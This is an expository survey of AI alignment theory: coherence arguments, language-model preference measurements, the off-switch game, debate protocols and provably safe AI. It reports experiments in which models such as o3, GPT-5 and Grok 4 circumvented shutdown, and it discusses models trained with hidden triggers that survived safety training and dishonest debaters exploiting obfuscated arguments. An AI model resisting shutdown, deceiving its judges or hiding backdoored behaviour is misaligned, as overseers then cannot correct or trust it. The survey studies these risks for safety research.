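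### A money pump

Philosophers often defend the axioms by showing what an agent that breaks them could lose. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online explainer, repeats an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Each move is worth $15 to her and costs $10 by taxi, so she goes from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Oakland, then back to San Jose. Each loop costs her $30 and leaves her where she began.

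This pump works only on a traveller who doesn't plan. Suppose she knows that exactly these three rides are on offer. She would take the last ride if she reached Oakland, so accepting the second ride means ending up in San Jose, which she likes less than San Francisco. She therefore stops in San Francisco, having paid $10 for a move she wanted. More elaborate pumps also work on travellers who plan ahead. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

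Money-pump arguments are separate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which does not involve losses. They need extra assumptions about which trades an agent will be offered and how it decides. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas AI safety researchers need the claim that training will produce systems whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

### From coherence to dangerous goals

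A coherence argument is an argument that an agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro gave one in 2007, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The full case for danger has five steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to lose something it values and gain nothing in return.
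2. Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
3. They will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.
4. A system that does so has goals in the everyday sense, so it steers the world towards particular results.
5. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so the system will seek resources and resist shutdown.

Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore develop subgoals related to resources, whatever its final goal.

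### Are incomplete preferences exploitable?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any theorem establishes the first step. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results that AI safety researchers usually cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention losses. Dutch book theorems concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem links avoiding needless losses to maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

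Thornley thinks advanced AI might not satisfy the completeness axiom. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

Gaps can expose an agent to a money pump. The owner of the egg and the dollar swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar, although neither swap went against her preferences. But her preferences didn't require the second swap, so she can keep the album by following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it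 knows which trades are coming and it plans ahead. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps either.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that gaps in an agent's preferences can harm it in another way. Suppose an agent values two goods that it cannot compare, and refuses any trade that would leave it with less of either. A coin flip decides whether it is offered ten units of the first good for one of the second, or ten of the second for one of the first. It refuses either offer and gains nothing. If it had committed in advance to accept whichever offer came, its expected gain would have been 4.5 units of each good. An agent that makes many such commitments starts to trade the goods at a consistent rate, as if its preferences were complete. This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards completeness,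 but the strength of that pressure depends on how often such offers arise and whether the agent can bind itself.

### Would AI avoid exploitation?

Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the second and third steps in 2023 and concluded that we cannot infer that advanced AI will act as a utility maximiser, even if we expect it to avoid exploitation. A money pump shows only that some sequence of offers would leave an agent worse off. The agent may never meet that sequence, or it may stop trading once it notices a loss. Removing every inconsistency could also use more resources than the agent would lose through an occasional bad trade.

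Training plausibly makes a system's preferences more consistent in situations that resemble the training tasks. Developers reward systems for results, and a system that spends resources on trades that return it to where it started gets worse results, so gradient descent will tend to remove the habit. But an inconsistency that never lowers the reward produces no gradient, so training has no tendency to correct it.

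### Does maximising utility mean having a goal?

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) disputes the fourth step. Suppose a robot only twitches, and a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of the universe in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function perfectly, but it has no goal in any worrying sense. A similar function exists for every possible behaviour, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also notes. We can therefore predict nothing about what a system will do if we know only that it maximises some utility function.

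The trick requires a utility function that can depend on every detail of history. The traveller's taxi loop is a mistake only if she values nothing but money and where she ends up, and she would be coherent if she enjoyed riding in circles. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) therefore considers values that depend only on the state of the world at some final time. This excludes some behaviour. For example, an agent that steers towards *X* when it could reach *Y*, and elsewhere towards *Y* when it could reach *X*, cannot strictly prefer either. However, the restriction to final states is an assumption about what the AI values and does not follow from the axioms.

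Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies more modestly that coherence arguments may not prove that advanced AI will have goals, but can still describe a force pushing it towards them. An agent that notices it is wasting something it values has a reason to change, and such changes tend to make it pursue its aims more consistently.

A simpler reply starts from what companies want rather than from the axioms. Companies want systems that complete long tasks, so they reward systems for completing them, and a system that does this well steers towards results. Shah accepts that people may build goal-directed AI for reasons like this. This argument is better than the one from coherence because it relies on what developers are known to do, and it makes the theorem largely unnecessary.

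### From goals to resisting shutdown

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses general theorems relevant to the last step, according to which most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose one action shuts an agent down for good, while another leads to a room with three exits, each to a different final state. If each of the four final states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is best in only one case out of four.

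Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument gives equal weight to every possibility, but training does not pick reward functions at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) therefore counts only the reward functions consistent with an agent's training. Its proof takes each one that makes shutdown optimal in a new situation and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep revisiting, which gives a reward function that favours avoiding shutdown. However, this count still doesn't show which reward functions training is likely to produce.

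In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have many goals. Survival might help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict that AI will resist shutdown even when it is about to cause a catastrophe, we would need to know its goals and how it weighs them.

### Measuring the utilities of language models

These arguments were about hypothetical systems until researchers began testing language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

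They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of ½, the probability is 84 per cent.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were a coin flip. The utility larger models assigned to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life about as much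 as ten American ones.

The results are good evidence of transitivity, but the method can hardly detect a failure of completeness. When two outcomes were close, models often chose the same letter whichever order the options appeared in. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging the two orders improves the fit. A preferential gap would produce the same 50–50 split. To tell indifference from a preferential gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changes.

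The answer format also affects the measured values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, unequal values reappeared. A ranking obtained by forced choice therefore need not appear when the model has another option. The model could still be biased and have learned that the neutral answer is the acceptable one.

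In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied a stricter test of consistency to seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, it would pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance allows, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows a different amount of noise for each outcome, so it can account for some violations of the rule, but not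 for a cycle like this one.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking reflects a different system of values absorbed from human writing. However, it took the equivalent of about four rankings to describe the model DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgements of which isotopes have longer half-lives. That question has only one correct ranking, so conflicting values cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

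How consistently language models choose varies by subject. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that no model's moral choices fitted a transitive pattern in all 12 sets of scenarios, which differed in severity and order of presentation. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a report that a reasoning model gives more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o. When the trolley question was reworded, GPT-4o gave utilitarian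 answers at least 99 per cent of the time, as did the reasoning models.

### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

A consistent ranking is dangerous only if it influences what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts:

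| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2 |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5 |

The models wrote better when told to, but the chance of a preferred outcome did not reliably affect the quality of their writing. They may not have believed in the sponsor, though harmful causes did make their work worse.

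Other behaviour does seem to depend on what is at stake. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied much more concern for the environment and for the other player's payoff than the choices did. Utilities fitted in one setting are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another unless researchers test them there.

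### What the theorem changed

The theorem influenced which problems alignment researchers studied much more than how engineers trained systems. If advanced AI will maximise some utility function, the urgent questions are which function to give it and how to stop it from resisting correction. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem of building a "corrigible" agent, which lets its programmers alter it or turn it off. Much of the early work on this problem, including the off-switch game, assumed an agent that maximises expected utility.

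Thornley later used a theorem to explain why the problem is hard. In Thorstad's account of it, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six conditions, including transitivity, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed to what it expects when the button is pressed. Completeness is not one of the six conditions, and Thornley proposes to solve the problem by giving the agent incomplete preferences.

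Such an agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers earning $3 to earning $2 if both futures last an hour, but it has no preference between earning $3 in one hour and any amount in two hours. Given a further condition, it will not spend anything to change its chance of being shut down. Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins. The reward shrinks each time the agent repeats the same length of run, so it learns to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can in the time available. Thorstad objects that such designs impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends incomplete preferences more broadly.

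Language models trained since these arguments appeared only partly resemble utility maximisers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times and measured how much of their error came from inconsistency rather than from repeating the same mistake. The share from inconsistency was larger when models reasoned for longer. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, and a system can make erratic mistakes while pursuing a fixed goal.

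Experiments on shutdown are a more direct test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the resistance in the three leading models they tested. Most of these models therefore probably resisted because of confusion about which instruction took priority, rather than a stable preference for survival. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. As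 Thorstad points out, the task involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would behave if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

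## Guarantees proposed for aligned AI

Predictions that advanced AI will resist shutdown usually concern a machine that treats its goal as certain. Some researchers have used the mathematics of expected utility to describe a machine that would accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Researchers have also proved theorems about AI systems that debate each other in front of a human judge, and have proposed proving that an AI system will do no harm. Hardly anyone has built a system that meets the conditions of these theorems, so the theorems' value depends mainly on whether those conditions could hold.

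### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a machine whose only aim is to benefit a person but which is unsure what that person wants. The machine can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits and the person always chooses correctly, only good actions go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

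But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. When *e* exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, so the machine should act without asking.

The threshold depends on the machine's confidence. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For *p* above one half, the machine should wait only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, which means that the person must be less likely to be wrong than the machine is:

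| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect person | Value of waiting, person errs 10 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A machine that keeps learning what people want may therefore become less willing to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their model, where the person's decision is the only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. They also accept that deferring can be wrong, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. Designers also cannot simply make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it would then choose worse actions.

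Later papers changed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person sometimes errs and the machine has no uncertainty, waiting is never the machine's best option. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine has information that the person lacks, and sometimes avoids shutdown even when helping a perfectly rational person. For example, it may know that a plan is safe but be unable to show this to a person who has good reason to stop it given the evidence they have.

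### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The theorems also assume that the machine has the right prior, meaning its starting probabilities for what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a mistake makes this assumption false. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and can advise the machine. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the −50 as +54. A machine with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person advises. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the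 expected result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever the person does.

Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the program forces the machine to obey the instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else, for an expected result of 0.9. Even this fails if the machine can avoid situations where the instruction takes effect.

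Carey adds that a wrong prior causes the same trouble. Suppose that in the off-switch game an action is worth 10 if good and −10 if bad. The probability that it is good is 0.6, but the machine's prior puts this at 0.99, and the person errs 2 per cent of the time. Under that prior, acting is worth 9.8 on average and waiting 9.7, so the machine acts. The true averages are 2 for acting and 5.8 for waiting. This is a serious objection, because people need an off switch most when something in the machine has gone wrong.

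Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to disable the module. A large reward for shutting down would make the machine shut down when nobody needs it to. Compensating the machine for what it loses by shutting down works only if it gains nothing by avoiding the shutdown button. Carey leaves this problem open.

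The off-switch game gave researchers a precise reason to study machines that are uncertain about their goals. It has not visibly changed how companies train and instruct language models to accept shutdown.

### Debate

The off-switch game needs a person who can tell good actions from bad ones, and some actions are too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner, which receives the reward. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

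One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many there are below 2⁶⁰, which is about a quintillion. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again, and so on. After 60 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

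A judge who checks a single proposed solution can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues point out that debate lets a judge handle problems in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer after polynomially many statements if both sides play their best. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate, and that the number of places to check grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

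Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and a real debate would need several further conditions:

- The judge must decide the final, simple claim correctly. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.
- Both debaters must find the best available statement, however much computation that takes.
- Training must reach something close to the best strategies and stay there. A system could learn honesty, forget how to answer lies, and then start losing to them.
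- Evidence that the debaters reveal, such as a passage from a document, must be genuine.
- Training by debate must produce systems about as capable as those trained without it, or developers will have a reason not to use it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never fully achieves its objective, because approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are never all zero. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Their premise is sound, but a nonzero error can be harmless, so the size of the shortfall matters. The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, so it does not help determine that size.

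### Experiments with human and model judges

Researchers have mostly tested debate by hiding information from the judge. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two search programs saw the picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only those pixels. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the human judges could not read. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters and either people or weaker language models as judges. The accuracies in per cent were:

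| Test | Judge | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 pixels | Image classifier | 48.2 (random pixels) | 85.2 |
| Digits, 6 pixels | Image classifier | 59.4 (random pixels) | 88.9 |
| Hidden story, human debaters | People | 74 (single adviser) | 84 |
| Hidden story, model debaters | People | 60 (no help) | 88 |
| Hidden story, model debaters | Language model | 48 (no help) | 76 |

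Accuracy in the digit game depended heavily on the rules. When the lying program did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start, accuracy fell to 59.7 per cent with 4 pixels and 74.4 per cent with 6.

These gains are large, but they come from tests in which the debaters know more than the judge, whereas safety researchers worry about debaters that reason better than the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both cases in 2024, using weaker language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On mathematics, coding and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

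### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. One tactic was to use ambiguous words and choose the convenient meaning later. For AI debaters, their remedy is to save a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent can ask the copy what it meant. Declaring a winner could also reward lying about probabilities. If the honest answer is 98 per cent and a liar says 99.99 per cent, the liar looks better 98 per cent of the time, so Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score for accuracy.

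They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a mistake but neither can find it. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

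Splitting the argument further doesn't help, because nearly every piece is true. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random finds the mistake only 2 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments short enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They could construct arguments with a hard-to-find mistake for every physics question they studied, which suggests that the problem extends beyond cryptography.

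The PSPACE theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption and proves that the side with the correct answer can still expect the larger reward, but a debater must write out the full argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

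### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid writing everything out by giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn.
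4. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge settles the last claim.

The prover gains in a round only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent probability of being true. The prover knows no more than that, so it cannot predict the direction of the estimator's error on any subclaim, and the estimator no longer has to find the false one.

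Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator of comparable size that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument has stability *ρ* if a probability *ε* of error in each subclaim creates a probability of at most *ρε* that the conclusion is overturned. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has *ρ* = 4, however many studies there are. A proof with ten essential steps has *ρ* = 10, since ten 1 per cent chances of error can add up to 10 per cent. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to those that rest on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give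 machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

The theorem allows for only slight imperfections in training. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy requires strategies within about 0.000005 of the best payoff, where the payoff in the final round is at most 1. The prover must also have stable arguments, with subclaims it can answer, for all but about 5 questions in a million. The limit on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

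The result about dishonest provers is an existence theorem. Its proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, but each step requires the true answers, so nobody can run the construction. Training would have to find a good estimator in some other way. The guarantee also covers only average behaviour over many questions, not the verdict on each one.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. Adam's published guarantee also had to be corrected, but unlike Adam, this method had not yet been used to train a leading model.

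### Guaranteed safe AI

Debate is meant to give a judge better evidence. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed to go further and prove that an AI system is safe. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

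Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs of this kind are the only path to controllable advanced AI. Their case depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A powerful, untrusted AI could search for a proof and a short, trusted program could check it, which the undecidability theorems do not rule out.

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as well as the symbols describe it. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce a dangerous virus would take a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body, and biology has nothing close to one. Many predictions also need more detailed measurements of the world's present state than anyone can make. Even a good proof about a physical device would hold only while the device stayed as described, so inspectors would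 have to keep checking it.

Dickson's objection is strongest against broad guarantees, such as that a system will never cause a catastrophe, and weaker against guarantees about a narrow task with a simple world model. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state exactly what it should do. Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for a chatbot that must not manipulate its users.

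In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) name two ways a provably safe system could still fail to prevent harm. The formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, or the system may perform so much worse than competing systems that nobody uses it.

### What cheaper proofs change

Software suits formal proof much better than the physical world does, because source code and the rules of the programming language define what a program does. The obstacle has been the amount of work proofs require. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose proof of correctness has eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. The proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years.

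AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to be good at this because their hallucinations do no harm, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. The proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee is useful and precise, but a program could meet it and still send someone's password to a stranger.

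Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. In AI safety, most of the difficulty already lay in writing specifications. Suppose a safety proof has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake and a 20 per cent chance of relying on a false assumption. The chance of at least one of these problems is at most 21 per cent. Checking the proof perfectly would lower that limit to 20 per cent.

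Proofs that are easy to produce can still help indirectly. Engineers could verify more of the ordinary software around a model, including the programs that limit its access to other computers and the kind of shutdown module that Carey recommends. A proof checker would also have caught the mistakes in the first convergence proof for Adam and in the earlier prover–estimator theorem. Researchers could remove one assumption at a time and see which theorems still hold, which would help them decide what to test. They would still need experiments to find out how often human judges err and whether training finds the required strategy, because no proof can establish either.

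### Theory first or experiments first?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, aims first for a mathematical theory of learning agents, then for algorithms with proved limits on their regret, meaning how much worse they do than the best available policy. Standard theorems of this kind assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the whole environment correctly, which is unrealistic for an agent smaller than its environment. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit of a sequence is zero and leave the rest open. The agent then prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. AdaGrad shows that a regret bound can lead to a useful algorithm, but Kosoy's agenda has so far produced theorems rather than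 a method that can compete with large networks, and a guarantee offers protection only if people use the algorithm it covers.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call for a theory of the networks that companies already train. They observe that current alignment methods, including direct preference optimisation, work by changing the data that a model learns from. Two networks can do equally well on those data but compute their answers differently and behave differently in new situations. Developers therefore need to know how data shape a network's internal structure during training, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

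Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their main theoretical argument on singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner weighs a solution's loss against its complexity. Suppose that an aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example, but a simpler, misaligned one has a learning coefficient lower by 10. After *n* examples, the aligned solution has an advantage of 0.01*n* from its lower loss and a handicap of 10 ln *n* from its greater complexity. If smaller terms are ignored, the misaligned solution is more probable until the learner has seen about 9,000 examples. Training on data that favour the right behaviour might therefore produce the wrong behaviour for a time. They concede that gradient descent may not select the same solution as a Bayesian learner, so the calculation gives a reason to investigate but does not predict what will happen in practice.

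Other defenders of theory value theorems as guides to design. Since 2021, John Wentworth has called for "selection theorems", which would show what kinds of agent a given training process tends to produce. Developers could then choose training conditions that favour safe agents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw on their proof to recommend giving the debaters different roles, making one state its uncertainty, and rewarding the other for predicting the direction of errors. Engineers can test such ideas without meeting the theorem's conditions, much as PPO's designers kept the idea of limiting each policy change but dropped the bound.

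Supporters of theory add that a theorem may still apply to systems far more capable than any tested so far. Critics answer that small departures from the assumptions can matter. For example, real training takes steps of finite size with rounded numbers, and contractors can load the wrong data. Deciding what to prove may also be harder than proving it.

Researchers who favour experiments want to find failures in current systems and correct them before the next generation. Two of their experiments produced results that no theorem had predicted. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor, although the method did worse on some other tasks. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger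 appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

The disagreement depends largely on how many chances developers will get to find and fix dangerous behaviour. If it shows up early and the damage can be undone, they will probably learn more from repeated testing than from proofs about idealised systems. If a capable system could hide such behaviour during tests and then cause irreversible harm, success with weaker systems is poor evidence that it is safe, and a guarantee would be worth much more. Some supporters of experiments reply that developers should then give priority to creating more chances, for example by building systems in smaller steps.

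Dung and Mai recommend using several methods together, and they show that the benefit depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. Ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Debate and reinforcement learning from human feedback both depend on human judgement, so a mistake that most people make could cause both to fail. A verified shutdown module does not depend on the judges used in training, so it could be worth adding even though its proof covers only a small part of the system.
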